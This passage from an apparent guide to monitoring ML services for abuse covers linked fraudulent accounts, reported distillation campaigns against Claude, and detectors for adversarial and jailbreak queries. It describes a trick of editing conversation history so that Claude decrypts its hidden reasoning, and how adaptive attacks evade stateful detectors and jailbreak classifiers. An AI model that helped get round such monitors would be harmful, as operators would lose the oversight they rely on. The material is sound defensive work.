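| Time of sign-up | Accounts opened in a batch | A class or a company starts using the service |
| Payment method, stored as a keyed hash | One payer behind many accounts | An agency pays for its clients |
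| Network address, and whether it belongs to a home, office, data centre or VPN | A common origin | An office or mobile network shares one address |
| Device and software details | One machine or program behind many accounts | An employer issues identical laptops |
| Email domain and type of account | Disposable addresses, abuse of free offers | A customer wants privacy, or a school uses its discount |
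| Delay before the first query | Stockpiled accounts | A customer is waiting for a programmer |
| Later changes of key, card or network | A stolen or resold account | A customer changes banks or moves office |

Attackers know about most of these records. Anthropic's September report describes a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that the company traced to Alibaba. The accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which relay traffic through ordinary home connections. Each removes a link that an operator might otherwise find.

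Attackers have a harder time hiding that one program is operating the accounts. The accounts may share a prompt template, or send photos with the same unusual dimensions. Identical inputs are a less useful sign, because an attacker who divides 50,000 photos among 200 accounts has no reason to submit the same photo twice. Synchronised activity can also link accounts, and the company can sometimes provoke it. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillers whose software switches automatically to another route when a company blocks the first. If the photo company bans fifty accounts at noon and thirty quiet ones become busy by 12:05, they probably all belong to the same campaign.

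### Accounts as a graph

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Here each point is an account, and a line joins two accounts that have something in common. A shared payment card means more than a shared mobile network, so each line needs a weight. One simple choice is

$$w = \ln\frac{N}{n}$$

where $N$ is the number of accounts on the service and $n$ is the number that have the shared attribute. The fraction $n/N$ is roughly the chance that an unrelated account would have it too, so rarer attributes get larger weights. If two accounts share several attributes, the company adds the weights.

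Take seven accounts, A to G, on the photo service:

| Shared attribute | Accounts in the example | Accounts on the whole service | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | A, B, C | 3 | 8.8 |
| Device | C, D | 2 | 9.2 |
| Unusual email domain | E, F | 50 | 6.0 |
| VPN provider | B, D, E, F, G | 2,000 | 2.3 |

The company links two accounts when the total weight of what they share is at least 8. The shared card links accounts A, B and C, and the shared device links C to D. E and F share both the email domain and the VPN, which gives 8.3, so they are linked. G shares only the VPN, so it is not linked to any other account.

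Each group is a connected component, meaning a set of accounts that can be reached from one another by following lines. The two groups are {A, B, C, D} and {E, F}. A and D share nothing directly, but C connects them. If each of the four accounts in the first group sends 450 photos a day, none exceeds the company's limit of 500, but together they send 1,800.

Both groups could be wrong. The larger one depends on a single device, and D may have bought C's old laptop. E and F may share a VPN by chance, because a tenth of all customers use it, including about five of the fifty accounts with the unusual domain if the two are unrelated. People who choose obscure email providers are probably also more likely to use VPNs, and if so, adding the weights counts much the same evidence twice. The threshold matters even more, because if the company lowered it to 2, the VPN would put all seven accounts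 in one group of more than 2,000 customers.

The company can find linked accounts without comparing all of the roughly 200 million pairs among 20,000 accounts. It can keep a list of accounts for each card, device and email domain, and link only accounts that appear on the same short list. Appearing together on a long list, such as the one for the VPN, only strengthens a link between accounts that already share something rarer.

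The company can then apply its tests for volume, labels and coverage to each group as if the group were one customer. Kesarwani and colleagues' greedy search would tend to pick the biggest customers, whereas a shared card is a reason to group accounts regardless of what they sent.

### Forecasting which accounts will turn suspicious

Grouping applies to accounts that an attacker already controls. In *Forecasting Suspicious Account Activity at Large-Scale Online Service Providers*, Halawa, Ripeanu and colleagues (2018) tried to predict which honest accounts attackers would take over next. They used four months of login records from an unnamed service with hundreds of millions of users. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the earlier logins of accounts that the service later flagged as suspicious. They left a gap between those logins and the flag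 so that the classifier would learn how future victims behave rather than how attackers do.

The classifier used one week of logins to predict which accounts the service would flag over the following month. It found 50.6% of them, with a precision of 18.3% and a false-alarm rate of 0.49%. These figures imply that the service flagged about 0.22% of accounts. At the same rates, the photo company would have about 43 such accounts, and the classifier would correctly identify 22 of them but also flag 98 honest customers. Those predictions are accurate enough for deciding whose activity to log in more detail, but banning people based on them would be indefensible.

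The result applies to stolen accounts but not to accounts that attackers open, which have no legitimate history to learn from. The test also used the service's own flags as ground truth, and Halawa and colleagues point out that an account without a flag may still have misbehaved. Stolen accounts still matter for model extraction, because Anthropic found that the proxy services supplying distillers often use access keys stolen from legitimate companies. A stolen key comes with an old account, a normal payment history and a plausible baseline.

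Forecasts of which users are vulnerable can also help detect fake accounts, even when their accuracy is low. Halawa and colleagues cite earlier work on social networks in which a detector built on such forecasts clearly outperformed competing detectors.

### The campaigns against Claude

The largest published cases of linked accounts are the distillation campaigns against US language models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of sending Claude more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 queries per account, or seven a day if spread over three months, which is fewer than many people send to a chatbot. But some accounts sent far more than others. Moonshot's 3.4 million queries came through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each.

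Anthropic found the campaigns partly through the volume, structure and focus of the prompts, and in DeepSeek's case through shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. It attributed them using network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Anthropic used the metadata to trace DeepSeek's campaign to specific researchers there, and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's public product plans.

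Moonshot used several types of account, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. The companies also bought access from commercial proxy services. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' queries with those of unrelated customers. For comparison, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons in the second half of 2025, so even 24,000 accounts are a small part of the abuse its staff have to sort through.

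In September, Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February. The table combines both reports. Account counts often cover only part of a campaign.

| Company | Period | Queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| Moonshot AI | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million | Not given |
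| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

The other two companies were SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax again, which set up its own proxy service through a shell company.

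Grouping linked accounts has limits. After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Grouping may therefore identify the proxy service but not its client. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. Because those requests came from real users, they would have been as varied as ordinary use. A company that buys old transcripts, as SenseTime did, doesn't need an account.

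### The joint advisory and other companies' accounts

The NSA, CISA and FBI issued their advisory in the same month. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The agencies say that the activity began by late 2024 and that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

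They list five ways in:

- the AI companies' own programming interfaces
- cloud providers that host the models
- aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one account and remove information about the user
- proxy services known as "transfer stations", which get around regional restrictions
- premium subscriptions, bought in bulk and shared among developers

The first and last of these leave sign-up records with the model's developer. When users go through an aggregator, the developer may see only one large customer, unless the aggregator passes on an identifier for each user.

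The agencies recommend three measures: detecting unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour; subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers; and sharing information between model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators. Without shared information, if a campaign splits its queries equally across five companies, each company sees only a fifth of them.

Some of the advisory's dates are doubtful. The agencies include Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025. The mistake doesn't undermine the general account, which agrees with Anthropic's on five of the six companies, although the two accounts may share evidence.

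Anthropic notes that OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025 and that Google published a report on it in 2026. OpenAI's July 2026 case shows better than any of Anthropic's cases why an operator needs to group linked accounts. Users in that case averaged four suspicious prompts each, which reveals almost nothing about any one user.

### What fell by 90 to 99%

In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, Anthropic estimates that new defences have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%, though it calls the evidence early. In *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, the company says distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens", which make up the text Claude writes while working towards an answer. This measure doesn't count final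 answers, queries or fraudulent accounts.

Claude's programming interface returns this reasoning encrypted, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue. Distillers found they could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing the earlier part of the conversation. To prevent this, the service now checks that the earlier messages, instructions and tools are the same as when Claude produced the reasoning, and returns an error if they aren't, according to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*.

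Anthropic first applied this rule to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the highest concentration of distillation abuse among new accounts. That is some of the best evidence that account age is a useful signal. But limiting the rule to new accounts makes old ones worth buying or stealing. On its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic applies the rule to every account.

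Under a second rule, which applies to several models, only the account that produced a piece of reasoning, or an account linked to it, can have Claude read it again. Accounts in the same registered organisation are linked automatically, so an honest company with forty accounts can still reuse reasoning across them. If a distiller hides the links between its accounts and one is banned, it can't have Claude read that account's reasoning from a new one.

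In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, the Chinese journalist 许 (2026) describes two further layers. One is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. At just under that rate, it would still wrongly block almost 1,000 of every million honest requests. The other deters repeated attempts with tighter limits and, since 24 September, charges for blocked requests. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Several of these measures started within weeks of one another, so we can't tell from the overall fall how much each one contributed.

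Distillers who get only summaries of a model's reasoning still get much of the benefit, rather than losing 90 to 99% of it. 许 reports that in Anthropic's tests, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while a model trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%.

The estimate also leaves out campaigns Anthropic hasn't noticed, and some of the lost extraction may have moved elsewhere. In its September report, Anthropic describes Zhipu giving up on extracting Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills and turning to an older Claude model and a rival company's best model, because their safeguards were weaker.

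### Whether "attack" is the right word

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Others have questioned how Anthropic describes the activity. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Interconnects' response to the February post, argues that "distillation" here mostly means making synthetic training data, which nearly every AI developer does. Academics and small companies in the US have trained on the outputs of commercial models for years, against the terms of service, and nobody has taken action against them.

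The same article calls DeepSeek's 150,000 queries negligible for training a language model. It estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. The assessment of DeepSeek was fair in February, but Anthropic counted about eighty times as many queries from DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

Interconnects also called it almost impossible to stop distillation through distributed accounts. Anthropic's October figures don't really contradict this, because Anthropic's main defence was to make what the accounts could collect less valuable.

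Linked accounts also bear on the unsettled legal question of whether distillation is trade-secret theft. LawAI, a legal research institute, doubts that ordinary outputs can be trade secrets when anyone with an account can get them. It thinks the best argument for theft is that coordinated proxy accounts let a distiller learn more than a normal customer could. LawAI treats full, non-public reasoning as a different case, and Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of taking such reasoning. An operator who may need to prove theft should keep both the queries and the evidence that links the accounts.

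For monitoring, the contract matters more than the label. The photo company's terms can forbid both opening accounts under false names and training a rival model.

### Innocent groups

A class of thirty students may open thirty accounts in ten minutes, from one network, on identical laptops. Comparing inputs can help distinguish the class from an attacker, because students doing the same exercise send similar inputs, while an attacker's accounts divide up the work and rarely repeat one another. The class's activity also stops when the lesson ends. A school's name on the sign-up form is weak evidence of a real class, because Anthropic found that fraudsters exploited educational, security researcher and start-up accounts more than other types.

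When a company signs up 400 employees for a service on the same day, their accounts share a card, an email domain and an office network, so they form a tight group on the graph. The company isn't hiding anything and would probably be glad to register them as one organisation. A group of 400 accounts with unrelated names and disposable email addresses that all use the same device is much harder to explain.

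The formula for weights counts only the photo service's own customers, so it can give too much weight to a network that many people share. A mobile provider may put thousands of people behind one address, but if only three of them use the photo service, the address gets a weight of 8.8, the same as the shared payment card. The service's operator should therefore cap the weight of any network that it knows many people share.

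Resellers are the most difficult case. An agency that checks photos for sixty small shops and an illicit proxy, or "transfer station", may both pay with one card and run all their accounts from one program. Unlike the proxy, the agency can name its clients and has permission to resell. Some of the proxy's customers just want access to a model, so some of the people using a fraudulent group of accounts may have done nothing worse than choose a dubious supplier.

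Privacy tools are the weakest evidence on their own. Alibaba's accounts used virtual cards and disposable addresses, but many honest people use those too, just as they use VPNs. If 200 attacking accounts joined the 2,000 honest customers on the photo service's most popular VPN, a rule that flagged every account using it would be wrong about ten of every eleven.

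## Inputs that look adversarial or resemble earlier inputs

An operator can read query volumes, label counts and sign-up records without looking at what customers send. An operator who examines the inputs can check whether a photo looks manipulated and, separately, whether it belongs to a series, such as forty slightly different photos of one handbag. Detectors that judge one input at a time have mostly failed against attackers who know how the detectors work. Stateful detection, which compares each query with earlier ones, makes an attack harder to hide, but attacks adapted to it have succeeded too.

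### Comparing a photo with a simplified copy

An adversarial example usually depends on small, precise changes to the pixels. If the operator removes fine detail from the photo, the model's answer may change back, whereas an honest photo of a shoe still looks like a shoe. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, built a detector on this idea. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the photo and keep the probability of each label.
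2. Make a simplified copy, either by reducing the number of colour levels or by smoothing each pixel with its neighbours.
3. Run the model on the copy.
4. Add up the differences between the two sets of probabilities, and flag the photo if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the altered handbag photo gets 0.62 for "permitted" and 0.33 for "counterfeit", while its simplified copy gets 0.12 and 0.83. Each score differs by 0.50, so the total difference is 1.0. An ordinary shoe photo, when simplified, might go from 0.97 to 0.95 for "permitted" and from 0.01 to 0.03 for "counterfeit", a total difference of 0.04. With a threshold of 0.4, the company would flag only the handbag photo.

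Xu and colleagues tested the method on eleven attacks and three standard sets of images. It caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 85% on both CIFAR-10 (tiny photos in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photos in 1,000 classes). A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports rates of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks known at the time. The false-alarm rate in the main tests was about 5%. At that rate, the photo service would wrongly flag about 100,000 photos a day. The company would also have to run its model at least twice on every photo.

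Papernot describes a detector that instead finds the training examples that the model processes most like the new input and checks whether their labels agree. If the model labels a photo "permitted" but its closest training photos are mostly counterfeit handbags, the company has a reason to doubt the label. The model's confidence is less reliable because an attacker can usually raise it by altering the input.

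### Attackers who know the detector

The attackers in the feature squeezing tests didn't know there was a detector. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) found that existing attacks could get past the detector just by using stronger settings, with little visible change to the image.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the specific defence. The detectors relied on properties that adversarial examples supposedly share, but Carlini and Wagner concluded that adversarial examples don't need to have them.

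There is also a theoretical reason to doubt such detectors. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a robust detector could, in principle, turn it into a robust classifier. Suppose a model with a detector handles every alteration up to a size $\epsilon$, meaning that it either flags the altered image or labels it correctly. The new classifier treats an image as follows:

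1. If the detector accepts the image, use the model's label.
2. If the detector flags it, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

If an attacker has altered a photo by at most $\epsilon/2$, the search will find an image, because the original photo is within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered one and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ of the original, so by assumption its label is correct. The classifier therefore withstands every alteration up to $\epsilon/2$.

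The search would take far too long to run in practice, but the proof can be used to check whether a detector's published results are plausible. Suppose a detector is said to handle 90% of CIFAR-10 photos when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. According to the proof, there should then be a classifier that handles 90% at 4 levels, but the best known classifier managed about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. The check doesn't prove that a particular detector is broken, but researchers who retested many of these detectors broke them completely.

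Language models have the same problem. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues) tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including classifiers that flag malicious prompts. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero.

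The photo company can still log a detector's score. Many attackers will use a published tool without adapting it. Xu and colleagues point out that an operator gains a lot from noticing failed attempts as well as successful ones. An attacker who tests adaptations on the service also produces a series of similar photos, which is easier to recognise than any single photo.

### Distance to an account's earlier photos

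*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed the first detector of this kind for evasion. The detector stores each account's recent queries and measures how far each new photo is from the most similar stored ones.

Comparing pixels directly would be easy to evade, since rotating a photo slightly changes nearly every pixel. Chen and colleagues instead trained a neural network, the similarity encoder, to turn each photo into 256 numbers, so that photos which look alike get similar numbers. The training minimises

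$$L = \lVert e_i - e_p \rVert^2 + \max\left(0,\ m^2 - \lVert e_j - e_n \rVert^2\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the encoding of a photo, and $e_p$ is the encoding of the same photo after a slight alteration, such as rotating or brightening it. The first term pulls these two encodings together. The encodings $e_j$ and $e_n$ belong to two unrelated photos, and the second term pushes them apart until they are at least $m$ apart. The history holds only encodings, so the operator doesn't need to keep the photos.

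For a new photo $x$, the detector finds the $k$ closest photos in the account's history, $x_1$ to $x_k$, and calculates the average distance:

$$\bar d(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert E(x) - E(x_i) \rVert$$

where $E$ is the encoder. An average below the threshold raises an alert. Chen and colleagues used $k = 50$ and set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the training photos if someone sent them all in random order.

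This simplified example uses three neighbours, as in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), and two numbers per photo instead of 256. Suppose the new photo's encoding is (5, 5) and the threshold is 1.5.

| Earlier photo | Handbag seller: encoding | Distance | Honest shop: encoding | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5.0, 5.3) | 0.3 | (2, 5) | 3 |
| 2 | (4.6, 5.0) | 0.4 | (5, 1) | 4 |
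| 3 | (5.3, 5.4) | 0.5 | (8, 9) | 5 |
| 4 | (9, 8) | 5.0 | (11, 13) | 10 |
| Average of the nearest three | | 0.4 | | 4 |

The seller's average is well below 1.5 and the shop's is well above it. The seller's fourth photo makes no difference because the rule uses only the nearest ones. Adding unrelated photos therefore doesn't hide an attack, unless the attacker sends so many that they push the earlier versions out of the history. Innocent resends of one file would average 0, so the company should first remove exact repeats.

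On CIFAR-10, one standard attack needed about 14,700 queries to produce an adversarial example and triggered 288 detections. Another needed about 325,000 queries and triggered 6,377. Both averaged one detection every 51 queries, which is about the maximum rate because the rule needs 50 earlier images and resets after each detection. If the operator closed the account after every detection, the attacker would need hundreds of accounts to produce one adversarial image.

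Chen and colleagues then attacked their own detector by transforming each photo before sending it, so that successive queries looked less alike. Their best attack, which used a second neural network to make the transformations, succeeded 76% of the time and set off 97 detections on average. The same attack set off only 12 detections with a simpler detector that compared pixels, so using the encoder made the attack easier to detect. An attacker who waited for a 100-hour history to expire after each of the 97 detections would need more than a year.

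Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect an attacker who prepares the photo elsewhere. It also doesn't address ordinary misclassifications. Their classifier was right 92% of the time, so an attacker who would accept any wrong label could expect one within about 13 photos.

### PRADA and the spread of distances

Extraction leaves a different pattern, because the attacker wants varied answers and the photos needn't be near-copies of one another. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) examines the distances between them. In the extraction attacks it studied, the attacker starts with a few real images and generates synthetic ones by altering earlier images by a fixed amount, so many of the distances are almost the same. The distances between an honest customer's images should roughly follow a normal distribution.

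PRADA works on one account at a time:

1. When a new image arrives, find its label and measure the distance to the nearest earlier image with the same label.
2. Add that distance to the account's list. If it is large enough, also keep the image for future comparisons.
3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, leave out any that are over three standard deviations from the mean.
4. Test whether the rest look normally distributed, and raise an alert if they don't.

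For the last step, Juuti and colleagues use the Shapiro–Wilk test:

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\, x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}$$

The $x_{(i)}$ are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, and the constants $a_i$ come from how a normal sample of that size would be spread. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed and falls as they depart from normality.

On MNIST, a threshold of 0.96 gave no false alarms. It detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries, and a third after 5,560, because the third attack's first 5,000 queries were random images. On a set of German traffic signs, a threshold of 0.87 also gave no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. Raising the threshold to 0.94 detected all four after 430 to 5,020 queries, but caused false alarms in 0.1% of the 50-query blocks from honest clients.

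That last figure excludes one kind of legitimate client, a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. At 0.94, such clients set off many false alarms. The photo company has the same problem with any shop that photographs each shoe from five angles.

PRADA is also fairly easy to evade. Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker could restore a normal-looking spread by adding three to ten filler queries for every real one, and noted that splitting the queries among enough accounts also works. *ES Attack* (2020) describes a different way of generating images for extraction, and PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 queries examined. PRADA mostly raised the alarm soon after an attacker switched to synthetic images, so someone querying the photo company's model with 50,000 real product photos from the web would probably never trigger it.

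### Blacklight's fingerprints

Both of those detectors keep a separate history for each account, so an attacker can start afresh with a new one. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, put every account's queries into one store. To make this fast enough, they replaced the encoder with a fingerprint made of hashes:

1. Round every colour value in the image to a multiple of 50, which removes most tiny alterations.
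2. Write all the values in one long row, and take every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for larger images).
3. Hash each run together with a secret random value.
4. Keep the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order. These are the fingerprint.
5. Raise an alert if more than 25 of the 50 match the fingerprint of any one earlier image.

A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 colour values, which form 3,053 overlapping runs of 20. If one value still differs after rounding, it changes at most 20 runs and, on average, less than one of the 50 hashes in the fingerprint. Two near-copies therefore share most of their hashes. An attacker can't work out which parts of the image produced the fingerprint without the secret value. The operator changes that value whenever it empties the store, for example once a day.

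Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on models for four image datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. On average, four of the attacks triggered an alert within 2 to 7 queries. The fifth, which starts from an unrelated image and changes it slowly, triggered one after an average of 19 to 48. The false-alarm rate was below 0.1%.

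Blacklight also flagged at least 95% of the queries in those four attacks. When it refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Li and colleagues ran the detector from Chen and colleagues on the same attacks, and it flagged fewer than 2% of the queries because it clears its history after every alert. Against that detector, attackers who carried on from new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. An attacker who waited for Blacklight's daily reset after every refusal would have needed about three years to complete the fastest attack.

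The 0.1% false-alarm rate comes from standard test images, which resemble one another less often than product photos do. A shop may photograph the same shoe in six colours on the same white table, and two marketplaces may upload the same manufacturer's picture at different sizes. If all accounts share one store of earlier inputs, the marketplaces' pictures would match even though neither customer has done anything unusual. The company should measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic before relying on the published figure.

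### Adapted attacks and later designs

Most of these results stopped holding in 2023. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) noticed that an attacker can learn from a refusal that two images were too similar. They modified six known attacks to use refusals to decide how different to make their queries. The unmodified attacks never succeeded against Blacklight. Against Blacklight and two later defences, on every dataset in the main comparison, at least one modified attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. The extra queries would have cost an attacker between $1 and $18 at commercial prices.

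Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem, because widening the definition of "similar" catches more spaced-out attacks but also flags more honest customers whose photos look alike. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rates of a general class of these defences in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

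The modified attacks depend on seeing the defence react. Chen and colleagues anticipated part of this and suggested delaying a ban, for instance until the account's query count next reached a power of two, so that the attacker couldn't tell which photo had caused it. A monitor that records matches and answers as usual reveals even less to the attacker. If the photo company does refuse some queries, it could also count the refusals, since an attacker testing the limit collects many of them. Feng and colleagues measured whether the attacks succeeded, so their results don't show whether an analyst reading the log would have noticed them.

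Several newer designs reportedly withstand these attacks. *AdvQDet* (2024) uses a stronger image encoder. It detected six of the modified attacks within three queries on average and cut their success rate to zero. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) builds a graph by linking each query to the most similar earlier one, then uses a neural network to classify the graph's shape. In published tests, it outperformed earlier defences against both ordinary and adapted attacks. Blacklight also looked unbeatable in its first tests, so these results are tentative until other researchers have tried to break the newer designs.

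Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, add a second kind of evidence, the model's scores. An attacker chooses each image in response to the last answer, so the scores tend to drift in one direction. Stills from a security camera look just as similar to one another, but their scores should go up and down at random. The detector first collects series of at least 15 similar images, using a loose definition of "similar". It then takes the score of one label, the one the model gave the first image, and applies the Ljung–Box test:

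$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the series, $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between scores that are $k$ queries apart, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. A large $Q$ means earlier scores help predict later ones. The detector raises an alert if unrelated scores would produce a $Q$ at least that large less than 2.5% of the time.

Lee and colleagues tested it on streams that mixed attack queries with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. Averaged over five attacks, it caught all the attack queries, with a false-alarm rate of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. Blacklight's false-alarm rates were 31% and 42%, mostly because of the stills. The paper defines this rate in two incompatible ways, but 31% is roughly what Blacklight would get by flagging every still, since stills were 29% of the innocent images. When Lee and colleagues adjusted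 Blacklight to avoid these false alarms, it caught only 67% and 54% of the attack queries.

| Detector | Whose queries it compares | Reported false alarms | Queries before an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One account's | 0.1%, by choice of threshold | About 51 |
| PRADA, digits | One account's | 0% | 120 to 5,560 |
| PRADA, traffic signs | One account's | 0.1%, without repeated photos of one sign | 430 to 5,020 |
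| Blacklight | All accounts' | Under 0.1% | 2 to 48 |
| Lee and colleagues | The whole stream's | 0% to 6%, with camera stills | 20 to 45 on average |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the attacks, images and definitions of a false alarm differ. PRADA's rows concern extraction and the others evasion.

The score test suits the photo company well because its log already includes the scores. A steady climb in the score for "permitted" is stronger evidence of an attack than similarity alone, but it isn't conclusive. An honest seller who keeps re-cropping a wrongly rejected photo until it passes is also responding to the model's answers, and the scores may climb in much the same way.

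### Queries that match training records

The operator can use the same fingerprints to detect a burst of queries that match training records, which Papernot suggests as a sign of membership inference. The operator fingerprints all the training data and checks each new query against those fingerprints. In a label-only attack, each training record the attacker tests would produce a match followed by a series of near-copies.

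Papernot suggested this as a possible basis for monitoring but didn't test it, so there is no published detection rate. A rough calculation shows when it might work. Suppose one in 500 queries to a hospital's model normally matches a training scan, because a doctor has uploaded an old image again. Someone then submits the scans of 300 people to find out which of them were in the training data. If 60 were, the account produces 60 matches, where the hospital would expect 0.6. If only 3 were, it produces 3 matches, and an innocent account would produce at least that many in about one of every 43 batches of 300 queries.

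The rule therefore works best against someone who already has a good idea of who is in the data. It is useless against someone who sends one scan to find out about one neighbour, and one scan can be enough when the model returns confidence scores.

The list of fingerprints is itself a risk, because anyone who obtained it and had a copy of someone's scan could check whether that person was in the training data without using the model. The hospital should therefore use keyed fingerprints here, as in the query log. It should also avoid any visible reaction to a match, such as a refusal or a delay, because the attacker could infer from it that the person was in the training data.

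### Classifiers for prompts and answers

Operators of language models often run classifiers alongside the model. A prompt classifier scores the input, and an output classifier scores the answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it. If a score exceeds a limit, the service blocks the exchange. To catch prompt injection, the operator also has to run a classifier on the web pages, emails and tool results that the model reads, since the user's message may be harmless.

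Every score is worth logging, including the low ones. The record should contain the score, the threshold in force, the classifier's version, the category (such as jailbreak or injection) and the piece of text that produced the score.

*Constitutional Classifiers*, published by Anthropic in early 2025, gives some of the most detailed published error rates. It describes one classifier for prompts and another for answers, aimed mainly at requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They blocked an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

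*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic, or 500 in every million requests. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more thorough one. This arrangement uses about a fortieth of the computation of running a thorough classifier on everything. Both systems cover a narrow range of subjects, and a filter meant to stop every kind of jailbreak would probably make more mistakes.

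The two-stage design also produces a useful log event, the near miss, with no extra computation. A near miss occurs when the lightweight classifier escalates an exchange to the thorough one, which clears it. The user sees nothing unusual, but the operator has a record that something about the prompt resembled an attack.

### Why repeated near misses matter more than one

Suppose a classifier gives each prompt a score from 0 to 1, the service blocks anything above 0.9, and 1% of harmless prompts score between 0.6 and 0.9. A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day will have 10,000 of these near misses, so a single near miss is very weak evidence of an attack. If a user's prompts were independent of one another, the chance of six or more near misses among 20 harmless prompts would be about 1 in 30 million.

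Near misses usually aren't independent. A nurse who often asks about overdoses might have a near miss on one prompt in five, on average, and would then have six or more in 20 prompts about a fifth of the time. As with other counts of filter hits, an analyst can't tell the nurse from an attacker by the number alone. The wording of the prompts can help, because the nurse asks about different drugs and patients, while someone working on a jailbreak keeps asking for the same thing in different words.

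The operator can measure this the same way as with photos. A text encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and the average distance to the user's nearest earlier prompts shows whether the new one is a variation on them. Chen and colleagues tested their detector only on images but suggested that it could work in other fields with a suitable encoder. An attacker who rewords a prompt completely but keeps its meaning will be harder to catch, so the encoder has to respond more to meaning than to vocabulary.

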